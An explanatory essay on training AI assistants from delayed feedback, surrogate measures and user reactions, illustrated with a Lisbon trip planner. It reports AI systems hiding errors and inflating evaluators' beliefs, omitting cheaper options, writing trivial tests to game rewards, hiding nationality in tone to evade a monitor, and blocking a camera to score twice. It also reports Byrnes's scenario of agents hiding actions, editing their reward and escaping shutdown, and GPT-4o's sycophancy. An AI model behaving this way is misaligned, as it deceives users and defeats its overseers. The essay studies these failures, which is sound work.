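If CUDA installs half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 on average, while one that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 5.7. With these numbers, standard training will teach the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator thinks a hidden error is more than 83% likely.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where an agent scores higher by making evaluators overestimate its results more. They also define *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some real value to stop evaluators underestimating its results. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They proved that if standard training with unlimited comparisons selects a policy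 that isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

The two papers describe different gaps in what the evaluator knows. In Lang and colleagues' example, the failure has already happened but the evaluator can't see it. In the television example, the customer can't yet know how the purchase will turn out. Delaying the evaluation by a month solves only the customer's problem. The Lisbon assistant concealed that it had confused two streets, so the traveller gave full marks to an afternoon spent outside the wrong house, and she would have given the same rating a month later.

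A learner could instead allow for what evaluators can't see. In four test cases where standard training failed, Lang and colleagues gave the learner an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs, and it found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. With real people, the developer would have to find out what each evaluator believed. Even a perfect model of those beliefs may not be enough. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much the evaluator would mind that setting.

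RLHS has a milder version of this weakness. Its usual form, *partial hindsight*, shows the evaluator what happened with the chosen product but not what the other products were like. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained this way recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option and didn't mention a $770 one that also had adjustable racks. The customer's dishwasher worked as promised, so the evaluator had no reason to object. *Oracle hindsight*, which reveals all the facts, would have exposed the omission.

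### A good decision that ends badly

Evaluators who can see the consequences may make a different mistake, which is to let the outcome affect how they rate the decision itself. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The surgery would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

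The students knew the risk and had instructions to evaluate the quality of the thinking. Across the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people who each saw one version. Ratings were now 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

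*Outcome bias* weakens the suggestion that a developer could ask a traveller separately how the trip went and whether the advice was sound. An airport strike, for example, will probably still affect her answer about the advice.

How much this matters depends on how the learner uses the ratings. A learner that treats each rating as a judgment of the decision will penalize good advice that was followed by bad luck. But if the learner averages ratings over many trips to find which advice leads to good results, the ratings should reflect the outcomes. Good and bad luck then cancel, as long as the ratings are in proportion to how good or bad the outcomes were. The students' ratings of decisions would not meet this condition, because a death lowered the rating by only 0.9 on a scale from −3 to 3. That is reasonable for a judgment of the physician but far too small as a measure of the loss.

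Hindsight scores are less reliable when disasters are rare. Suppose a short flight connection saves an hour but causes a missed flight on one trip in 50. A developer who collects 20 hindsight scores has a 67% chance of seeing no missed flights, in which case they would conclude that the short connection is an improvement. A person who knows the odds can take the risk into account before anyone travels.

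Baron and Hershey accept that judging by outcomes is often reasonable. If the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the judge. An assistant trained on early ratings is in a similar position, because its training favours whatever makes its advice look good. So outcome bias is a stronger reason to ask about results and average the answers than to go back to early ratings.

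Memory adds another distortion, since a score given a month later measures remembered utility. BITE's participants also had to recall what they had asked and which part of the answer they had used, and some found their browsing history helpful. RLHS largely avoids this problem by showing the conversation and its outcome together.

### What a simulator can get wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can tolerate an inaccurate world model, because the assistant's messages can't alter the model's errors. Their results partly support this. Replacing the large simulator with the small model lowered utility from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

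But the assistant may still learn to exploit an error that it can't alter. If a simulator always predicts that guests enjoy hilltop hotels, the assistant will learn to recommend them to everybody, including people with bad knees. In the shopping task, the simulator only had to compare a product's features with a stated requirement. To simulate the Lisbon trip, it would have to predict the father's difficulty on the steep street without knowing about his knee.

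The simulation also has to continue for long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a daily discount of 0.9 and rewards that range from 0 to 1, this limit is 4.3 after seven days and 0.4 after thirty. A month of simulation would therefore capture nearly everything, but only because the discount gives later days almost no weight. A developer who cares equally about every month of a year-long relationship can't take the same reassurance from the limit. The proof also assumes that the consequences shown to the evaluator are accurate.

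### Rewarding a forecast instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite for future AI systems that outperform people. They worry that a very capable agent will find a plan whose results look excellent but that works in a way nobody understands. Judging the plan by its results would then reward all of it, including any step that tampered with the measurement.

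MONA stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the expected return, which includes later rewards. MONA chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + approval

*Approval* is an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later, made without observing its consequences. The agent therefore ignores rewards from later steps, as the TAMER system did, but it can still learn to plan ahead when the overseer recognizes how a step will help later.

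The researchers tested the idea in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An evaluator checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, while the program that follows earns 1 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Under ordinary training, the totals are 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 1 at the first step, so the agent has no reason to switch to easy tests. In the experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests and poor programs. The agent trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests the researchers had kept aside.

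In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor didn't detect. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality didn't affect its decisions.

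The third was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent used one box to block the camera and then collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which gave it more opportunity to cheat.

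In another test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the evaluator's forecast with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the model finished the decision, and they used the result as approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. They say RLHS, which uses simulated hindsight, may be exposed to this kind of failure.

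How far the warning applies depends on the outcome measure. The measure in the loan task was deliberately wrong, since it rewarded decisions that matched nationality. An agent that pursued a simulated outcome would do less harm if that outcome tracked what travellers care about. Farquhar and colleagues argue that with a very capable agent, nobody may be able to tell whether the outcome does track this.

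### What each approach protects against

MONA has no defence against a single misleading message. If the assistant's misleading description of a hotel makes the overseer expect a better trip, the overseer's approval rises, just as an early rating would. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and give flattery as an example of a problem that needs other methods. MONA also rules out good plans that nobody recognises in advance, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because ordinary monitoring could still catch most cheating.

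| Problem | Early ratings | RLHS | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message makes a plan sound better than it is | No protection | Protects if the simulation reveals the truth | No protection |
| An early step secretly sets up a later reward | No protection if training covers the whole conversation | No protection if the outcome measure can be fooled | Removes the incentive |
| A bad consequence that nobody foresees or simulates | No protection | No protection | No protection |
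| A good plan that looks bad beforehand | Discourages it | Can reward it | Discourages it |

Real scores collected later would help with the unforeseen consequence if the traveller notices it, but they would not stop an assistant from raising its score without improving the trip. Suppose the assistant learns to say in its first message that Lisbon is often disappointing. Travellers then arrive with low expectations and rate the same trip an 8 instead of a 7. A learner that trains on the score given a month later will reinforce the message. An overseer who asks how the message will improve the trip has no reason to approve it.

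Late scores have the advantage in the case of the father's knee. An overseer who doesn't know about it may approve of the hilltop hotel on every trip, while late scores would eventually show that some travellers suffer there. MONA's rule keeps an action's observed consequences out of the reward for that action, but an overseer could still study how earlier trips went before making a forecast. A developer might therefore train the assistant on the overseers' forecasts and use late scores to find out where those forecasts go wrong. The overseers would learn to ask about stairs and bad knees, and could approve of an assistant that asked too. If the developer instead adjusted the forecasts automatically to match each new batch of scores, the approval would soon reward the gloomy first message as well.

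## Early measurements that stand in for late satisfaction

A developer who can't wait a month for travellers' scores can measure something that happens sooner. Travellers save a plan or abandon it within minutes, and they book or cancel within days. A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Surrogates are common in medicine, where a trial of a heart drug may measure blood pressure because heart attacks can take years to occur.

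### Saved plans and satisfied travellers

Suppose 80% of travellers who save a plan are later satisfied with the trip, compared with 40% of those who don't. If half of all travellers save their plans, 60% are satisfied overall. A new version of the assistant then raises the share who save to 70%. If the 80% and 40% satisfaction rates still hold, overall satisfaction should rise to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%.

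The statistician Ross Prentice set out the condition for this kind of inference in 1989. Let W be the version of the assistant, S whether the traveller saves the plan, and Y whether she is later satisfied. The condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once we know whether someone saved the plan, knowing which version they used must not help us predict their satisfaction. Prentice also required the early measurement, S, to be informative about later satisfaction, Y.

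Now suppose the new version gets its extra saves by nagging travellers. The 20% who give in like the plan no better than before, so 40% of them are still satisfied. Satisfaction among savers falls to (50 × 80% + 20 × 40%) / 70, or 69%, and overall satisfaction doesn't change.

| Version | Save the plan | Satisfied savers | Satisfied non-savers | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
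| New, with better plans | 70% | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| New, with nagging | 70% | 69% | 40% | 60% |

Nagging violates Prentice's condition because a save is now weaker evidence of later satisfaction than it was under the old version. A surrogate can also miss a real improvement. If the assistant starts asking about bad knees, trips may get much better while the number of saves stays the same.

One measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues combine several into a *surrogate index*. The index is the average late outcome among past users with the same early measurements S and the same background characteristics X:

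index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

A developer estimates the index from past trips with known scores, then calculates it for everyone in a new experiment. The estimated effect of the new version is its users' average index minus the old version's. This requires three assumptions:

- The developer assigns versions at random, or the groups are comparable once X is taken into account.
- Given S and X, the version has no further connection with Y. This is Prentice's condition again, applied to all the measurements together.
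- The relationship between S, X and Y is the same in the experiment as in the past data. It might not be if the past data came from summer holidays and the experiment takes place in winter.

Suppose the developer also records whether savers reopen the plan before they travel. In the past, two-thirds of savers did, and 90% of those were satisfied, compared with 60% of the rest. If the travellers who saved because of nagging never reopen their plans, the index predicts overall satisfaction of 64%. This is closer to the true 60% than the earlier prediction of 68%, but still too high, because travellers who gave in to nagging are less satisfied than past savers who didn't reopen their plans.

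### Podcasts that people return to

Recommender systems usually suggest whatever a user is most likely to try. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a system at the streaming service Spotify that aims for lasting habits instead. It scores each podcast by

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

Return days are the days a user comes back to a podcast in the two months after first hearing it. A podcast with a 10% chance of a first listen and 2 expected return days scores 0.3. One with a 6% chance and 9 expected return days scores 0.6, so the system ranks it higher even though a user is less likely to try it.

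The system relies on the assumption that after a first listen, people's later listening doesn't depend on whether they found the podcast through a recommendation or a search. This is a version of Prentice's condition, and it lets the system learn from first listens anywhere in the app.

Maystre and colleagues tested the system by giving each user one recommendation on the home screen. For 37% of users, every method tested picked the same podcast. Among the rest, the new system led to fewer first listens than the usual approach but 81% more minutes spent on the recommended podcast over 60 days. The predicted return days also matched the actual ones almost exactly, which supports the assumption. In a nine-week test on a whole row of recommendations, the new system raised total podcast listening in the eighth week by 1.7%. The effect took weeks to build, so a short test would have underestimated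 it.

A new podcast has no 60-day record, however, so this system gave all new podcasts the same default number of return days. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, developed a way to learn sooner. A *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, is one in which a system repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for the options it chose. Their method works as follows:

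1. From 200 older podcasts with complete records, learn how often listeners return on each day, how much podcasts differ, and how well early days predict later ones.
2. Use the average of the older podcasts as the first forecast for a new one, with a measure of how uncertain it is.
3. Every day, compare the listening so far with the forecast, and revise the forecast for all the remaining days too. Someone who found the podcast ten days ago provides ten days of evidence, and someone who found it yesterday provides one.
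4. Add up the daily forecasts to get the expected return days.
5. To make a recommendation, draw a plausible number of return days for each podcast at random, and recommend the podcast with the highest draw.

Steps 2 to 4 are a *Bayesian filter*. Step 5 is *Thompson sampling*, which gives a podcast with an uncertain forecast some chance of being recommended, so that the system can learn more about it.

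The arithmetic is easier to follow if we use only the total for the first week. The revised forecast is then

old forecast + c / (b + v/n) × (observed − expected)

Here *observed* and *expected* are return days in the first week, and *n* is the number of listeners. The variance is *b* between podcasts and *v* between listeners to the same podcast. The covariance *c* measures how strongly first-week and total return days rise together across podcasts. Suppose podcasts average 1 return day in the first week and 4 in total, with b = 0.25, v = 2.25 and c = 1. If a new podcast has one listener, who returns on 2 days in the first week, the forecast of total return days rises only from 4 to 4.4. If it has 100 listeners who return on 2 days on average, the forecast rises to 7.7.

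In Spotify's data, eight days of listening explained half of the variation in podcasts' average return days, given enough listeners, and a month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated six months of recommendations using real listening records. A system that used only whether people returned the next day did about as well as their filter for the first month, then stopped improving because it kept recommending the wrong podcasts. A system that waited for complete records made uninformed choices for 60 days. Their filter did almost as well as a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data immediately.

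In a longer paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how much a system of this kind loses by recommending podcasts other than the best one. Apart from a small rounding error, this limit is e^(−V) times the limit for a system that waits, where V measures how much the early data reduce uncertainty about a podcast. If early listening halves the standard deviation of that uncertainty, V is ln 2 and the limit halves.

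The paper also reports a two-month live test, involving hundreds of millions of users, against the earlier system, which waited 60 days. Listening time per recommendation shown rose by more than 50% for new podcasts and by more than 10% for all podcasts. Return days per recommendation also rose by more than 10% overall. The live system ranked podcasts by their forecasts and left out the random draws in step 5, so the gains came from the filter alone.

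This case is unusually easy because the early measurements are part of the late outcome. A podcast's first ten days count towards its 60-day total, but the score the Lisbon traveller gives a month later includes nothing she did on the evening she booked. The filter also depends heavily on what it learned from older podcasts. When Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues removed that knowledge in a simulation, the filter did no better than waiting for the full outcome. A trip planner would need many complete records, from the first message to the final score, before it could learn quickly from a few early signs. Even 60 days of listening measures a habit, which may not be the same as satisfaction.

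### Predicting what people would answer

A more direct approach is to ask people, but few reply. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues) describes a large recommendation platform that asks users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale from 1 to 5. About 2% respond, and only one interaction in thousands has a rating. Behaviour is a poor substitute for the missing ratings. In more than two million rated interactions, people who had finished the same proportion of an item often gave very different ratings.

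The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability that a user would rate an item 4 or 5. The reward for recommending the item is the user's engagement, such as time spent, multiplied by this probability. If the probability is below a threshold of 0.75, the reward is zero. Suppose someone watches two videos for ten minutes each, with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The rewards are 9 and 0, but without the threshold they would be 9 and 6. In live tests, the version without the threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

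In live experiments that lasted over a month, Christakopoulou and colleagues compared this system with one that rewarded engagement alone. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Users also dismissed 3.03% fewer items, although dismissals played no part in the training. All three effects were small improvements. The team had already reported live tests of the approach in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021).

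Most of the ratings were high, perhaps because people prefer to rate things they enjoyed. Suppose half of all users are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied users and 1% of the others reply. The response rate is then 2%, as on this platform, and 75% of the answers are positive. Sending ten times as many surveys would give the same 75%.

The researchers gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, which helped the network recognise unsatisfying items. They then adjusted its predictions to match the share of high ratings in the survey, so the predictions still reflect the views of the kind of people who answer. To measure the bias, a developer could choose a few hundred users at random and keep asking them, or pay them, until nearly all reply.

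### Reasons for coming back

*Retention*, the share of users who return to a service, can be measured for every user without a survey. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. The companion trial, in which wanting and liking diverged, is one example.

Zou and colleagues study a related problem, which they call *tolerance*. Someone opens a recommended video, realises that they don't want it, and keeps watching for a while anyway. Most systems record this as a success. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents said such experiences repeatedly wasted their time and frustrated them. On a large video platform, the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67% when the researchers stopped treating these views as full evidence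 of interest.

In this case, paying attention to people's frustration also improved retention. But the field test measured success by retention, so it doesn't show how much more satisfied people were.

For some tasks, leaving is a sign of success. Someone an assistant helped through a divorce may stop using it because the divorce is over, and rewarding retention would penalize the assistant for this. A happy traveller might not plan another trip for a year, in which case her return would come later than the satisfaction score it was meant to stand in for.

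### Rewards from heart rates and exam results

Silver and Sutton propose basing reward on measured consequences, which would give a system many surrogates to choose from. For example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and step count for a user who wants to get fitter, and on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

They describe this as optimisation on two levels. The agent learns to raise the measurements, which arrive constantly, while occasional reports of satisfaction change which measurements count and by how much. A little human feedback could therefore guide a great deal of learning.

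Like a surrogate index, such a reward function uses early measurements to estimate a later outcome that people care about. But Athey and her colleagues designed the index to evaluate a change that somebody has already chosen, while Silver and Sutton's agent would search for whatever raises the estimate. If travellers who walk more tend to give higher scores, the agent might book hotels at the top of steep streets, where the father's painful climbs would add to the step count. The traveller's poor score would later reduce the weight on steps, at least for people like her.

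Steven Byrnes objects that this kind of correction will eventually stop working. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he imagines an agent that earns its fitness reward by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Byrnes thinks that changing the reward and retraining the agent works well for now when a developer notices such behaviour. But an agent good enough at planning would expect the developer to intervene and treat this as one more obstacle. It could hide what it was doing until nobody could switch it off.

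Second, he argues that an agent chooses between plans by what it has learned to value, which may differ from the reward. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would feel good. Some people who are already addicted take medication that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward. An agent might likewise edit its reward function to protect whatever it had come to value. The reward function can correct a bad plan only after the agent has carried it out, and by then the agent may have escaped the developer's control.

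The proposed network that computes the reward would take the user's requests into account, so it might recognise that shaking a tracker has nothing to do with fitness. This partly answers Byrnes's worry in another post, *Foom & Doom 2*, that such failures will return because reinforcement-learning rewards are written in code, not natural language. However, an agent could still search for cases that the network misjudges.

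It seems developers will have to solve the reward hacking that customers notice, because nobody will pay for an agent they can see cheating. But Byrnes expects agents to become more impressive and more profitable for quite a while even if the underlying problem remains, so commercial success wouldn't show that anyone had solved it.

His prediction about highly capable agents is hard to test in advance, but feedback can fail in a simpler way with today's assistants. For example, if the traveller at the wrong house had reported being delighted, that report would have increased the weight on whatever measurements were high that day.

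### Why good predictors fail

In the past, saves predicted satisfaction because a good plan made people more likely to save it and to enjoy the trip, and nobody was trying to raise saves by other means. An assistant that optimises saves will try anything that produces them, including nagging users, which is easier than planning a better trip. In a well-known example from medicine, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because these are a warning sign, until a large trial in 1989 found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

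Optimising a surrogate also favours plans it overestimates, even when nobody finds a trick like nagging. Suppose the true quality of plans varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the surrogate predicts it with random errors of the same size. If the assistant picks the plan with the highest prediction, that plan is on average 1.1 points worse than predicted when there are 10 to choose from, and 2.3 points worse when there are 1,000. The chosen plan still gets better on average as the search widens.

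The Bayesian filter corrects for this by pulling extreme results towards the average, as it did for the podcast with only one listener. The correction is accurate only if new podcasts resemble older ones. A producer who learned how the system works could release an episode every day for ten days and then stop. The forecast would be too high at first but would fall as listeners stopped returning.

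### Checking against the late outcome

A developer who uses a surrogate can keep collecting some late scores to check it. For example, the developer can compare late scores from people with the same surrogate value before and after a change. If the developer asks 100 savers a month after the nagging begins, about 69 will be satisfied instead of the expected 80. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 11 is probably not due to chance. Asking 100 travellers of all kinds would be less informative, because the gap between the predicted 68% and the actual 60% is only 8 points.

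Another check is to keep a random group of travellers on the old version and compare the two groups' late scores. This doesn't rely on a surrogate, so it can also detect the benefit of asking about bad knees. It needs more data, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 68%, the developer needs about 560 replies from each group. At a 2% response rate, that means asking 28,000 travellers per group.

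Both checks take as long as the outcome takes to appear, and the developer may have replaced the assistant by then. A 60-day test also can't detect harm that begins in the third month.

It also matters whether the check is independent of the reward. In their live tests, Christakopoulou and colleagues used a separate model to measure satisfied engagement, with a different design from the reward model. This guards against errors peculiar to the reward model, but both models predict survey answers, so they could share any bias in who responds. Late scores also lose their independence if the developer retrains the assistant on every batch, since that would reward the gloomy first message about Lisbon. The developer would then also need other evidence, such as records of whether the trip achieved what the traveller had asked for.

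## Training chatbots on users' reactions

Users react to a chatbot's answers during the conversation, which gives its developer an early measurement without having to ask for one. The Lisbon traveller might press a thumbs-up button under the hotel recommendation, reply that she wants a different area, or book and never write again. These reactions arrive within minutes from someone planning a real trip. A developer who uses them as reward is treating them as a surrogate for her later satisfaction. Prentice's condition therefore applies, so a thumbs-up has to predict a good trip as well after training as it did before.

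### What a reaction can reveal

An *explicit* reaction is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down. An *implicit* reaction is anything else the user writes or does that lets a developer infer a rating.

| Reaction | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | She liked the answer when she read it | Whether the hotel will suit her father |
| Thumbs down | Something was wrong | What was wrong |
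| A correction, such as "that museum closes on Mondays" | A specific error, if she is right | Whether the rest of the plan is any good |
| The same request in new words | She didn't get what she wanted | Whether the answer was bad or the request unclear |
| Thanks | She may be content, or just polite | Whether she will use the plan |
| Silence | Very little | Whether she booked, gave up or got distracted |

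Most of these reactions are foresight judgements, since nobody has travelled yet. Quick tasks are an exception. A programmer can run the chatbot's code and report a real consequence a minute later by pasting in the error message. The traveller could do the same only if she returned to the conversation from Lisbon to complain about the steep street.

Useful comments are also rare. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only about 4% contained any feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users and grouped the obstacles to giving good feedback under common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for late satisfaction, because someone who can't yet check an answer can't say what is wrong with it. In a second study, 20 people gave more and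 better feedback when the interface helped them express it, so chatbot design causes some of the scarcity.

### Learning from the next message

FACA, the customer-service method, reduces each reply to +1, 0 or −1. Other methods from 2026 try to use what the reply says. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a chatbot can often correct its answer once it has read the user's complaint. Their method, *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), trains the model to give the corrected kind of answer without needing the complaint:

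1. Take a conversation, the model's answer and the user's next message.
2. Show the model the same conversation again, with the next message added as a hint and an instruction to use it as a guide.
3. Go through the original answer one word-piece at a time, and calculate how probable each piece is with the hint and without it.
4. Make the pieces that the hint favours more likely in future, and the others less likely.

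The training signal for each piece is

log(probability with the hint / probability without it)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies with a full sentence beginning "YES", and the user complains. Suppose the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.88 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.5 to 0.05. The signals are 0.10 and −2.30, so training barely affects the "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it.

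Hindsight credit assignment also compares an action's probability with and without later information, but it multiplies the result by a score. SDPO has no score, so the model has to infer from the message whether the user was pleased. This makes the instruction in step 2 important, because a model that only guessed which answer came before the complaint would give a higher probability to the full sentence, since that kind of answer provokes such a complaint.

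Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 50,000 replies from 14,000 real conversations, which came from a collection selected for signs of feedback. They also tried a random sample of the same size. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were:

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
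| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the training needed no ratings or reward model. The answers in the data came from older OpenAI models, so Qwen3-8B learned from complaints about other systems' mistakes. With a smaller model, SDPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, while training the model to imitate the logged answers lowered it to 18.9. But imitation is a weak baseline, because users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations. The smaller model also got worse at maths and coding, where its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

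SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 replies. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 replies, the model soon adjusted to the new preference.

If the user's next message is about something else, the signal is close to zero. A traveller who moves on from hotels to flights teaches the model almost nothing about the hotel, which seems right. The method is more vulnerable to a user who is confidently wrong. If she insists that the museum opens on Mondays when it doesn't, the model may learn to doubt a correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish helpful user replies from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

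Another difficulty is that a correction may apply to everyone or only to the person who made it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each user's reply into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request. A *fix* is something that every good answer needed, such as a correct fact. A *spec* is a preference that a good answer could have ignored, and *null* covers everything else, including new requests. If the traveller wrote that the hotel had closed down, that would be a fix. Her father's preference for flat streets would be a spec, and a request to translate a menu would be null. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while specs train a separate component that checks each new request and answer to decide whether the answer needs refining. Without this separation, one user's preference for flat streets could change the recommendations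 everyone receives.

### Errors that users notice and models miss

AlpacaEval, on which SDPO made some of its clearest gains, uses an automatic judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such judges overlook much of what feedback contributes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two models revise faulty answers, with and without a user's complaint. For one set of answers, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models, had planted the errors and written the complaints. The second set came from real conversations and included only complaints that should apply to anyone who asked the same question, about half of the total.

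| Answers | Model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better revision. For the real complaints, it chose the one that solved the problem only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. An AI judge seems to miss the same errors that a capable model can't find without the complaint.

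The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real conversations. For real complaints, "fixed" meant that an AI grader judged that the revision had addressed the complaint, and a revision written in response to the complaint has an obvious advantage on that test. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the grader (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On planted errors, where the right answer was known, agreement was 0.81. The judge still chose the corrected version of Gemini 3 Flash's answers only 55% of the time.

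### Thanks for a failed attempt

Complaints are more informative than thanks, because people seldom complain without a reason but often say thank you without one. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such replies. Each day, a small model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 127 runs, each lasting between 14 days and a year, in a simulated online shop and on a customer-service benchmark.

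In some runs the judge had access to the true outcome, and in others the model judged its own work. Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a "feedback sense", which received the user's request and reaction but not the model's work. It could rate an attempt as good or bad, or give no rating.

Models that judged themselves improved and then declined. An early version of the feedback sense treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The next version had a teacher model and far more varied examples, but it still mistook users politely giving up for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to those given the true outcome for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of the models that judged themselves,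 even though few of the attempts they trained on were failures. Strict judging keeps mistakes out of training but leaves the model little to learn from. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

In the shop, the simulated user knew whether the purchase was right, but in the customer-service tasks, the customer saw only the conversation and couldn't tell whether the agent had really changed the booking or the account. The feedback sense read these customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. If an agent succeeds at one task in five and customers thank it equally often whether it succeeds or fails, 80% of the thanks are for failures, however accurately the judge reads them.

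The experiments used very small models and simulated users, so a larger chatbot might not decline as fast. A larger size wouldn't help with the customer-service problem, because Kongsilp's explanation is that a reaction can't contain information the user doesn't have. The traveller in Lisbon, for example, would have thanked her assistant before she found out she was at the wrong house.

### The GPT-4o update

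In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it newer data.

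Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions. No release test measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or accuracy.

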